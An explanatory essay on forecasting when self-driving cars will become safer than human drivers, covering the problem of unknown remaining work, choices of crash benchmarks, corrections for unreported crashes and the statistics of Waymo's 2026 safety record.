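# Forecasting when self-driving cars will be safer than human drivers, and the problem of unknown difficulty

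## What is being forecast, and what the onion problem is

In a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and accelerates, using cameras, radar or laser sensors to track the road and the people on it. The industry grew out of robot races that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held in the 2000s. Google began its own project in 2009, which became Waymo in 2016, and the carmaker Tesla began installing its Autopilot system in 2014. Almost from the start, people inside and outside these companies have tried to predict the year in which the software would drive more safely than a person. Many of those years have passed. Wilkins recounts in *Tesla Executive Admits That Self-Driving Is Going Nowhere Fast* that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced in 2015 that cars would drive themselves completely in 2017.

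Part of the trouble is that "self-driving" covers vehicles that differ in who is responsible for the driving and where they can go.

### Supervised and driverless cars

Supervised driving is automated driving in which a human must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's Full Self-Driving worked this way in April 2023. According to Fortune (2023), it assisted a driver who stayed fully responsible, with hands on the wheel and eyes on the road. An intervention, which engineers also call a disengagement, is a moment when the human takes over. Not every intervention means the system failed. Elon Musk said in episode 18 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Elon Musk*, that Tesla tries to separate drivers who took over for convenience from those who did so because Autopilot was going wrong.

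In a driverless car, nobody on board is responsible for the driving. Lex Fridman, introducing Waymo's then chief technology officer in the podcast episode *Dmitri Dolgov*, described a service open to the public with no safety driver and an empty driver's seat. The miles such cars travel count as driverless miles, which Waymo calls rider-only miles. The cars may still get remote assistance from people elsewhere.

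The gap between driver assistance and true self-driving is wider than it looks. Chris Urmson, who was technical director of Carnegie Mellon University's DARPA teams and later a leader of Google's project, illustrates it in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Chris Urmson* with an emergency braking system that catches half the cases in which the driver has missed a car ahead. As a backup to a human, it would be an enormous advance, comparable to seat belts. Without the human, it would hit every second car. Urmson adds that a maker whose braking aid works half the time has good reason to make it cheaper and fit it to more cars, neither of which makes it work more often. He therefore expected driver assistance and true self-driving to develop along separate paths. Musk has instead bet that a supervised system can improve until the supervisor is as unnecessary as a lift operator, a comparison he draws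 in his own Lex Fridman Podcast interview. Whoever is right, the crash rate of a supervised car measures the human and the machine together, so it gives a forecaster only limited evidence about the machine alone.

Where the car can drive matters too. A system's operating domain is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather its makers designed it for, such as the mapped streets of one city when it isn't snowing. On the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, a level 4 car drives itself within such a domain, while a level 5 car, as Wilkins describes it, goes wherever its passengers want with no intervention. Gizmodo has argued that the limited version is far more achievable, because planners can restrict the cars to a controlled set of conditions that they handle reliably. But success in those conditions leaves the problem of driving outside them unsolved.

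### The crossing date

In December 2015 Musk told Fortune (2015) that he would count level 4 autonomy with a lower probability of accident than a person's as success. This definition is usable because it replaces the vague idea of a car that "works" with two quantities, the system's crash risk per mile and the human benchmark. The human benchmark is the crash rate of the human drivers the system is compared with. The crossing date is when a given system's crash risk falls below that of human drivers, under a stated definition.

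On a graph of crash risk over time, the human benchmark is a nearly level line, and the system's risk is a curve that engineers hope will fall below it. Suppose that human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles and the system has 16. If the system's rate halves every year, it matches the human rate after two years and then falls below it. If each halving takes three years, matching the human rate takes six. If the system's rate stalls at 5, it never reaches the human rate. Musk reasoned similarly in a later episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast (episode 252, *Elon Musk*). He said that interventions per million miles were dropping fast and that, if the trend continued, the probability of an accident would at some point fall below the average human's.

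A driver can't estimate either line from personal experience. In his Lex Friedman Podcast interview, Urmson imagines a commuter who drives 60 miles a day with an assistance system and sees it work every day for a month. That is 1,800 miles, while he puts the distance between fatalities at roughly 85 million miles. Even a system that had a fatal crash every 850,000 miles on average, a hundred times the human rate, would complete 1,800 miles without one about 99.8% of the time.

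Each crossing date also applies to only one operating domain. The same software might cross on dry suburban streets years before it does in a snowstorm. Some driverless services may already have crossed inside their own cities, which would have to be judged from their crash records.

### Remaining work divided by speed

Where the crossing still lies ahead, the simplest forecast is a division:

time left = remaining work ÷ speed of progress

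Remaining work is whatever engineers must still solve to bring the risk curve down to the benchmark. Speed is how much of that work they solve in a year. Dividing the remaining work by the speed gives the time left. A traveller does the same calculation with miles and miles per hour, but can usually look up the distance on a map.

Suppose a team counts its work in problems of about equal size. It knows the number remaining to within a factor of 10, from 10 to 100, and its speed to within a factor of 2, from 5 to 10 problems a year. It could finish in as little as one year (10 problems at 10 a year) or need as many as 20 (100 problems at 5 a year). Counting from October 2026, the crossing date could fall anywhere between October 2027 and October 2046.

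| What the team knows | Problems remaining | Solved per year | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both quantities roughly | 10 to 100 | 5 to 10 | 1 to 20 |
| Its speed exactly | 10 to 100 | 10 | 1 to 10 |
| Its remaining work exactly | 50 | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 |

The two factors multiply, so the latest date is twenty times as far off as the earliest. Knowing the speed exactly would still leave a tenfold range, while knowing the number of remaining problems would narrow it to a factor of two. The example also uses a narrow meaning of "within a factor of 10", in which the top of the range is ten times the bottom. If the number of problems could instead be up to ten times higher or lower than the best guess, and the speed up to two times higher or lower, a central estimate of four years would stretch from about ten weeks to 80 years.

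Forecasters can measure how fast self-driving has progressed so far. It is harder to estimate how much work remains, and much of the uncertainty about self-driving comes from that estimate.

### The onion problem

The onion problem arises when solving one layer of a task reveals another, so past progress does not show how much work remains. The metaphor is common and has no single source.

Problems that appear only as others are solved can make a forecast far too optimistic. Suppose a team has 40 problems on its list and solves 10 a year, so it expects to finish in four years. But every four solutions expose three new problems. After two years, the team has solved 20 problems and found 15 new ones, so 35 remain on its list. It expected to be halfway done, but it has solved only an eighth of the eventual total of 160. In general, if a list starts with N problems and each solution exposes r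 new ones on average, the total is N ÷ (1 − r) if r is below 1. When r is 0.5, the 40 problems become 80 and take eight years to solve. When r is 0.9, they become 400 and take 40 years. If r is 1 or more, the list never empties. The team can measure r for the problems it has already solved, but r may be different for later ones.

Not every task is like this. In October 2022, Lex Fridman asked Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, for a timeline for autonomous driving (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Andrej Karpathy*, 2022). Karpathy contrasted it with building a bridge, where one could say, "We've built a million bridges before, here's how long that takes." A forecaster in that position doesn't need a theory of bridge-building, because the spread of past completion times already reflects the unexpected problems earlier builders ran into.

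It is somewhat harder to forecast how long a new task will take, even if engineers already know its parts. For example, a bridge longer than any before it has no record as a whole, but engineers can add up estimates based on records for its familiar foundations, towers and cables. The errors in those estimates partly cancel. If ten pieces are built one after another and each takes a year, give or take six months, the total is ten years, give or take about nineteen months, provided that the delays are independent.

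"No one has built autonomy," Karpathy said in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, and some parts had turned out much harder than others, some much easier. Forecasting by adding up the parts fails when the list is incomplete or the guesses about the listed parts are badly off, and by his account self-driving had both problems. When Fridman asked whether the forecast was still hard for someone working on the inside, Karpathy said yes.

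The history of the field supports his view, though it shows two different kinds of surprise. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Urmson says the early desert race took place in a static world, with good satellite positioning and no other moving traffic. The DARPA Urban Challenge, held on an air base, added moving vehicles whose next manoeuvre the cars had to predict. It still had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and the software had to work for only 60 miles. Public streets added all of these, along with road users who mostly behave well but occasionally do not, and Urmson now wanted cars that would drive for half a million miles. People in 2007 knew that cities contain pedestrians, but they could not see how much work each addition would take. The Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes makes a similar point in a talk transcript published by STVP (2024), the university's entrepreneurship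 centre. He says that getting a self-driving DeLorean to drift around a racetrack was relatively easy compared with getting a car to do the right thing in some everyday situations, such as approaching a crosswalk, which only seems trivial.

Other parts of the problem seem to have been missing from Musk's lists of the remaining work. In episode 18 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that what remained after motorway driving was traffic lights, complex intersections and complicated car parks. By episode 49, he named only complex traffic lights and very winding roads. In episode 252, he talked at length about other tasks. The car had to remember children who had disappeared behind a truck, and Tesla had to remove unpredictable delays between camera and steering. It also had to rebuild its neural networks to work on video from all the cameras at once. He said he had expected the problem to be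 very hard, and it was "way harder than even that". These were answers in conversation, not engineering plans, and Musk had already said in episode 49 that the hardest part was an accurate model of the objects around the car. Even so, his account of the remaining work had grown while the team was making progress. In a tweet of July 2021, which NDTV reproduces, he called the difficulty "obvious in retrospect".

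Karpathy still thought the problem was tractable and expected self-driving to work. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Fridman suggested that the human side of driving made a solution almost impossible to predict. Karpathy replied that there was "some fog of war", which in strategy games is the darkness over parts of the map a player has not explored. But he said one could also see the frontier of improvement and measure past progress. When he joined Tesla, its system barely kept its lane on the highway and needed three or four interventions between Palo Alto and San Francisco. About five years later, he considered it pretty competent.

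This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks we know nothing about how long the work will take. It gives a decent estimate of the speed of progress, but not of the remaining work to divide by that speed. A player who has cleared a hundred squares of a game map still doesn't know how large the map is. Fewer interventions on one highway route are also weak evidence about city streets. Even if no new kind of problem turns up, the last stretch may be slow if reliability improves by what Karpathy calls the march of nines, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, with each step taking about as much work as the one before.

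Karpathy's claim that no one had built autonomy also needs qualification. Waymo was already carrying passengers in driverless cars when Fridman interviewed Dolgov, nearly two hundred episodes earlier. That gave companies a precedent for small operating domains. A company opening in its second or third city can estimate how long the work will take partly from the first, much as a bridge-builder can use earlier bridges. The earlier cities become less reliable guides as the new one differs from them in weather, roads or drivers' habits. Karpathy had no finished example on which to base an estimate for a car that can go anywhere a person can drive.

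## Deciding what "safer than a human driver" means

Someone who predicts that self-driving cars will be safer than human drivers by 2030 has to decide which crashes count, where the cars drive, and which human drivers to compare them with. It is easier to forget to specify whether a crash counts when another driver caused it, whether the claim covers one company's fleet or any car on sale, and whether people may help the car remotely. Each choice can shift the date when the cars meet the standard by months or years, and a few can make the standard impossible to meet.

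A lower benchmark delays the date when self-driving cars become safer than human drivers, and the delay can be roughly calculated. If a system's crash risk halves every year, halving the benchmark delays the date by one year, and lowering it by a third delays it by about seven months. In general, the delay is the halving time multiplied by log₂(old benchmark ÷ new benchmark). The shifts below all assume a one-year halving time for illustration, and they would triple if halving took three years.

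### Which crashes count

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of their automated cars, which until June 2025 included almost any physical contact. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reviewed 736 of these reports in *Rise of the machines* and judged that a reasonable person might have reported only 22% of them to the police. Counting every contact therefore makes the automated cars' total more than four times as large, and nobody keeps a similar record of human drivers' minor contacts. A forecaster who compared all the automated cars' contacts with human drivers' police-reported crashes would put the date when self-driving cars become safer than human drivers about two years too late, because the two counts use different reporting rules.

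Police-reported crashes are a fairer measure, but reporting rules and habits vary. Arizona's reporting threshold was $300 of damage when California's and Texas's was $1,000. Waymo (2025) stopped showing police-reported crashes on its safety page, noting that crashes that only damage property are systematically missing from California's police data.

Using tows to measure crash severity can mislead, because driverless fleets tow any car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, sideswipes between vehicles going the same way made up 2.2 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. Counting only tows of the other vehicle lowered the ratio to 0.34.

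Injuries matter more than dents, but they are rarer, and deaths are rarer still. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the city streets where it operates have one injury crash per roughly 265,000 miles and one crash with a serious injury or death per 4.8 million. In Teoh and colleagues' data on human drivers, a vehicle was in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Even if a system became safer than humans on all these measures in the same month, nobody could confirm it for deaths until much later. Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough miles to judge deaths separately. A forecast about deaths should therefore specify whether it is about when a system becomes safer than humans or when someone can demonstrate it.

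Driverless cars also complicate injury counts because they often travel empty. Jang found that, among crashes above a severity threshold, someone was hurt in 66% of those involving human drivers and 28% of those involving driverless cars. When the driverless car had people in it, the share was 44%. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap, although trips with passengers may also differ in route and speed. Waymo replies that its injury count includes pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Empty cars belong in a forecast of harm to the public per mile because they have no occupants to injure, but including them would mislead a passenger who wants to know her own risk.

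Crash counts leave out other failures, so a fleet could have a lower injury rate than human drivers and still block fire engines. According to the news site Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations, playing down rare failures, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents.

The forecaster must also decide whether to count every crash or only those the car caused. Waymo counts them all, because it regards fault as a legal question. Teoh and colleagues judged that the automated vehicle was, or may have been, the main contributor in 23 of the 159 crashes that might have merited a police report, or about one in seven. If a system has 5 crashes per million miles and the human benchmark is 4, the system fails when all crashes count. But if it causes a seventh of its crashes and humans cause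 half of theirs, its at-fault rate is about 0.7 per million miles and the human rate is 2, so it passes when only at-fault crashes count.

An at-fault test would leave out crashes in which a self-driving car brakes oddly and gets hit from behind. It also relies on accounts that the companies write themselves. Jang had a language model read those accounts, and it identified the automated vehicle as the striking one in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was. Counting all crashes is cruder, but it leaves less room to argue about whether the forecast was right.

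### Where the car drives

The operating domain affects both lines on the graph, because human crash rates also vary by place. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A system with 3 injury crashes per million miles in both cities would be safer than human drivers in San Francisco but not in Phoenix. If a system's crash rate were the same in both cities and fell at the illustrative halving time, it would drop below the San Francisco benchmark about 21 months before the Phoenix one.

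Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven few freeway miles, and its cities get no appreciable snow. Safety on freeways and in snow therefore has to be assessed separately. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, kept to the same limits in its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), where he called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

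Requiring a car to go everywhere makes a poor test. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered the industry since 2016, argued in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Self-Driving Cars*, that driverless vehicles will always have a service area. He compared them to mobile phones, which people accept as real phones even though they get no signal in rural Alaska. To operate anywhere, a company also needs licences and staff who can fetch a stranded car. A forecast of cars that go "everywhere" could therefore stay unresolved for decades because of a few mountain tracks. A forecast can avoid this by naming the roads and weather it covers, such as all public roads in the fifty largest US cities, including freeways and snow.

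### Building the human benchmark

Analysts count the vehicles in police-reported crashes of the chosen kind, then divide by the miles that all vehicles drove in the same place and period. Counting crashes instead of vehicles is an easy mistake. Waymo's page lists 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the US in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, and 3.2 trillion miles driven. That makes 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's own record counts its vehicles, so it should be compared with the second figure. Comparing it with the first would make an average fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers.

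The next step is to match the human data to the conditions the robotaxis drive in. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) limits the human data to the vehicle types, road types and locations of Waymo's own driving. Even within a city, dense districts have more crashes per mile, so Waymo also weights each area by how much its cars drive there. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does four fifths of its driving in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of 5.2. If the fleet has 4 crashes per million miles, its crash rate is higher than the city's human average but lower than people would have if they split their driving the same way.

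This matching doesn't account for some differences. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day.

### Correcting for unreported crashes

Many crashes involving human drivers are never reported to police. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023), an NHTSA report, estimates that about 60% of property-damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The unreported injuries tend to be minor or moderate. Waymo applies the 32% correction to its benchmark for injuries of any severity, but does not adjust its benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

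If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, the police record the other 68%, so the full rate is the reported rate divided by 0.68, or about 1.47 times the reported rate. A reported rate of 2 injury crashes per million miles becomes 2.94. Adding 32% would give 2.64, which is too low. A system with 2.5 injury crashes per million miles therefore has a lower rate than human drivers, although the reported figures make it look worse. With the correction, self-driving cars are forecast to become safer than human drivers almost seven months earlier. If 60% of property-damage crashes go unreported, the multiplier for them is 1/0.40, or 2.5, and the date is about 16 months earlier.

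These multipliers are uncertain because estimates of how many crashes go unreported vary. Waymo's page attributes two different figures for unreported property-damage crashes to Blincoe and colleagues, 60% and 69.7%. Their summary gives 60%, which implies a multiplier of 2.5, while 69.7% would raise it to 3.3. NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* found that about 30% of all crashes went unreported in the survey completed in 2010, compared with 47% in 1981. Reporting rates may also vary between cities, so a national correction may be wrong for a particular city.

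Teoh and colleagues removed the self-driving cars' crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported, so they did not need to correct the human figures. This took judgement, and two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. As a check, they looked at how often the police had become involved, which was in 16% of the crashes judged not reportable and 68% of those judged clearly reportable.

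The two methods use very different human benchmarks. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's is 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is about 1.3. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of 1.47, which leaves a factor of about 3.5. Geography probably explains part of the remaining difference, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives most weight to the districts its cars use most. Each benchmark should be used only with its own method of counting the machine's crashes. If a forecast specifies only "the human injury rate in San Francisco", people could dispute whether a system with a rate between 1.3 and 6.7 is safer than a human driver.

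### Which human driver

The average human driver benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls the benchmark too low in its headline. Teoh and colleagues distinguish how humans actually drive from how well a human could drive, and consider both legitimate comparisons.

A sober benchmark matters more for deaths than for injuries. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that crashes caused by alcohol killed 11,921 of the 36,500 people who died on US roads in 2019, but injured only about 378,000 of the 4.5 million who were hurt. Without those crashes, the benchmark would fall by a third for deaths and about 8% for injuries. That delays the crossing by seven months for deaths and six or seven weeks for injuries. Both delays are somewhat overestimated, because drunk drivers also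 hit sober ones and because the drunk drivers' miles should be excluded too. Crashes with a distracted driver account for about 29% of both deaths and injuries, so excluding them would lower both benchmarks about equally.

An ideal driver is harder to use as a benchmark. Waymo has compared its software's collision avoidance with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Real people are only sometimes in that state, and nobody knows how many miles they drive in it, so there is no crash rate per mile to plot on the graph.

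The other half of the dispute is about equipment. Critics cited by Infobae argue that comparing sensor-equipped cars with an average fleet, including old vehicles and distracted drivers, mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo's figures suggest a smaller effect. The company estimates that such braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up roughly a quarter of all crashes, so it would remove about an eighth of the total. Waymo also cites an insurance study that compared its cars with the whole fleet and with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The results imply that the newer cars had about 15% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims per mile than the whole fleet, though rounding makes both numbers imprecise. If the human benchmark is 20% lower, self-driving cars pass it about four months later.

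The critics are right that the average fleet is an easier benchmark to beat, but on these figures newer equipment explains only a modest part of a large gap. However, the figures come from a company with a stake in the result, and a car bought in 2026 may be safer than one from 2018.

Waymo defends comparing its cars with the average human-driven fleet because that is the status quo its cars change, and points out that researchers judged electronic stability control in the same way. This is the right benchmark for a city deciding whether to admit a self-driving fleet, provided that the fleet replaces a typical mix of trips, but not for a careful driver with a new car who is deciding whether to give up driving. Forecasters can use either the average fleet or a careful driver in a new car as the benchmark, but they shouldn't switch between them after seeing the results.

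### Whose car, and who may help it

One fleet's safety record doesn't represent the whole industry. Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage data, and they warn that their results may not apply elsewhere.

Cars on sale to the public are even harder to judge. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) explains that police records do not show whether the automation was on, so researchers depend on figures that manufacturers volunteer. National averages are a poor comparison because the cars differ in age and in where they are driven, and the sources define crashes differently. When a human supervises, the figures also reflect the driver and the automation together. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Lee suggests a simple dividing line based on whether a crash victim would sue the company or the person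 behind the wheel. A forecast about "any car on sale" could require that the manufacturer accept responsibility for crashes.

Remote assistance raises the same question of who is driving. Waymo says its cars can request information from a person about an unusual scene while the software keeps driving. Remote operation, in which a distant person works the controls, is closer to human driving. The federal crash data put both under one label. Cruise, a now-defunct competitor, filed its driverless crashes under that label, while Waymo filed its own as having no operator. Jang excluded every crash with a remote operator or assistant on the form. This appeared to filter by technology, but it left almost only Waymo's crashes, 455 of 456.

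If the definition ruled out all remote help, a service could never count as safer than a human driver while it relied on that help, even if its cars hardly ever crashed. A more useful definition allows remote advice but not remote driving, and treats the advisers as part of the system. The forecast is then about the safety of the whole service, and doesn't show that the software could manage without help.

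### Five versions of the question

In the table, "not yet" means the evidence available in late 2026 is not enough to settle the question. All versions count crashes regardless of fault, and the first four allow remote assistance.

| Version of the question | Answer in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does Waymo's driverless fleet have fewer injury crashes per mile than average drivers on the same city streets? | Yes |
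| Does it have fewer fatal crashes per mile than average drivers on those streets? | Not yet |
| Does it have fewer injury crashes per mile than sober, attentive drivers of new cars on those streets? | Not yet |
| Does it have fewer injury crashes per mile than average drivers on all public roads in the fifty largest US cities, including freeways and snow? | Not yet |
| Can a private buyer get a car that drives anywhere a person can, without supervision or remote help, and has fewer injury crashes per mile than average drivers? | No |

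## Testing whether a system has already passed human drivers

Nobody can tell that a system has passed human drivers on the day it happens, because the two are then crashing equally often. The difference shows only after the system has improved further and driven enough miles for crashes to accumulate, which takes longest for the rarest crashes. Publication adds more delay. Waymo released its figures through June 2026 in September, and the IIHS study of crashes from 2021 to 2024 came out in July 2026. A forecaster therefore has to check whether a system has already passed human drivers before predicting when it will.

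### What a clean record can prove

The usual model treats crashes as independent events, with the same small chance of one in every mile. The number of crashes then follows a Poisson distribution. If the true rate is λ crashes per mile and the fleet drives n miles, the expected number is λn, and

probability of exactly k crashes = (λn)^k × e^(−λn) ÷ k!

The probability of no crashes is e^(−λn), where λn is the expected number of crashes. A fleet that averages two crashes over some distance has a 13.5% chance of covering it without any, so a crash-free record over that distance is weak evidence of a lower rate.

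The rule of three turns this into a quick test. With 95% confidence, a clean record rules out any rate that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λn), the probability of no events in n miles at rate λ, to 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, or almost exactly 3. If nothing happens in n miles, the upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n. The 95% is a property of the test, meaning that a system no safer than human drivers would pass it at most one time in twenty.

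About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles of driving in the United States. If a system drives 30 million miles without a death, the rule of three only shows with 95% confidence that its death rate is below 10 per 100 million miles, about eight times the human rate. The system would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to bring that limit down to 1.2.

Evidence that a system is dangerous can arrive much sooner. Human driving would average 0.024 deaths over 2 million miles, so a fleet with the same death rate would have only a 2.4% chance of killing someone in its first 2 million miles.

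### How many miles a comparison of deaths needs

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. By then, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009 and had been in 11 crashes, two of which involved injuries. At the rate for human drivers, one reported injury would be expected over that distance.

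| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, ... | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| a rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

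The 275 million is the rule of three with RAND's slightly lower death rate. The last row comes from a formula that compares the gap between the two rates with the random variation in crash counts:

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − λ))²

Here H is the human rate and λ is the system's true rate. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the gap between H and λ is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the miles needed. For a system only 5% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles. As the gap closes to zero, the distance grows without limit, so the test cannot detect the moment when a system passes human drivers.

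In the 2016 RAND report "Driving to Safety", Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 self-driving cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour, or about 22 million miles a year. To show with 95% confidence that the cars' fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 12.5 years. Showing that the rate was 20% lower would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release, and recommended adding other methods, such as simulation, scenario testing and pilot studies.

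Some of these assumptions now look pessimistic. Waymo says it drives over 4 million miles a week, roughly ten times as much as RAND's hypothetical fleet. At 200 million miles a year, and with Waymo's benchmarks, confirming a 20% improvement would take about two months for injury crashes, nearly three years for serious-injury crashes, and about 50 years for deaths.

A system much safer than human drivers needs fewer miles than that. RAND's formula is unreliable when few deaths are expected, but the Poisson distribution can be used directly. The table assumes 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers.

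| Deaths on the system's record | Miles needed to pass at 95% confidence | Chance of passing if its true rate is half the human one | Chance if it is a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million | 22% | 55% |
| 1 or fewer | 395 million | 31% | 75% |
| 2 or fewer | 525 million | 39% | 87% |
| 4 or fewer | 763 million | 52% | 96% |

A fleet with half the human death rate, which would save thousands of lives a year if it replaced all human driving, would thus fail the first test more than three times out of four. In the Center for Auto Safety's podcast episode *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman says that 300 million miles without a death would give 95% confidence, but that even an acceptably safe system would be unlikely to go that far without one, and a death the next day would undo the result. He expects a real answer after about a billion miles.

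RAND's analysis optimistically treated the human fatality rate as known and fixed. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. It has since risen somewhat. If the rate falls again, a system that had passed human drivers could become less safe than they are without any change in its own driving.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

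In September 2026 Waymo announced results from 271.3 million driverless miles, covering the period to the end of June. It said its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than expected from its human benchmark, a reduction of 82%, and in 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, a reduction of 95%.

A percentage doesn't show how many crashes it is based on, so a forecaster should recover the counts. Waymo had 841 fewer injury crashes than expected, an unrounded reduction of 82.12%. The expected number was therefore 841 ÷ 0.8212, or about 1,024, and Waymo had about 183. It had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.82%, so 55 ÷ 0.9482 gives 58 expected and 3 observed.

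| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution and assume the human benchmark is exact. A fleet that averages 8.8 serious crashes over this distance would have three or fewer 2.5% of the time, and one that averages 0.6 would have three or more, also 2.5% of the time. Dividing both averages by 58 gives the range in the last row. So three crashes are enough to show a large improvement, but too few to show whether Waymo's serious-injury rate is a seventh of the human rate or a ninetieth.

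The benchmark is a larger source of doubt than chance. But it would have to be nearly five times too high for the injury result to be compatible with no improvement, and more than six times too high for the serious-injury result. Without Waymo's correction for unreported injury crashes, the expected number would fall to about 696 and the reduction to 74%. San Francisco's benchmark is more doubtful because it is high and accounts for about 33 of the 58 expected serious crashes. Outside that city, Waymo had one serious crash where human drivers would be expected to have had about 25. Even at the pessimistic end of the interval, that is a reduction of at least 78%.

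The reduction varies by crash type. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where 404 were expected, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, where 169 were expected. Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, and better Waymo software can only partly prevent other drivers from hitting its cars from behind.

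Showing that a self-driving system modestly reduces deaths can take billions of miles, but showing that it reduces injuries takes far fewer. In a New York Times essay, Jonathan Slotkin compared Waymo's results after roughly 100 million miles to a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works. Some commentators think that even a few hundred million miles cannot support any conclusion, and CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) makes this argument in response to Slotkin.

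Waymo points out that the statistical significance of a difference in crash rates depends on the size of the difference and the number of crashes in the smaller sample, not on Waymo's small share of all driving. Earlier, it had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, a rate 71% below the human benchmark. Waymo calculated that this difference would have been statistically significant even if the human data covered only 10 million miles.

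Researchers who check a trial repeatedly use a stricter threshold at each check, because every check adds to the risk of a false positive. The same risk applies to Waymo's results, which are updated about once a quarter. No reasonable threshold would change the conclusion for 183 crashes against 1,024, but a first "significant" result on deaths could easily disappear with the next update.

### Why deaths remain unsettled

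At the human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have had only about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo would barely have passed the test, since a fleet at the human rate would have had a 4% chance of the same result.

The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, published in January 2026, describes two fatal crashes involving a Waymo, though the Waymo did not obviously cause either death. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, including a Waymo, and a person in another car died. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then hit and killed him.

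Counting such crashes again risks confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. The journalist David Zipper had written in Bloomberg that nobody yet knows whether robotaxis are safer. The Argument accuses him of using deaths per mile for people and fatal crashes per vehicle for Waymo, which would make Waymo look about twice as dangerous as it is. The article quotes Koopman's solution, which is to divide each death by the number of vehicles in the crash. Waymo then gets a third of a death for a three-vehicle crash and a seventh for a seven-vehicle one, or 0.47 in total. Human drivers would get about 1.6 over the 127 million miles that Waymo had reported at the time.

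The alternative is to count fatal crashes per vehicle for both Waymo and human drivers. Human drivers have one every 45 million miles in the IIHS data and every 56 million by The Argument's calculation, so they would have had five or six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo is very unlikely to have had more than three, because its three serious crashes include any fatal ones, unless a case is missing because there was no police report. If the expected number for human drivers is six, they would have two or fewer about 6% of the time and three or fewer about 15% of the time. A Waymo total of two or three would therefore be some evidence that it is safer, but would not meet the 95% standard.

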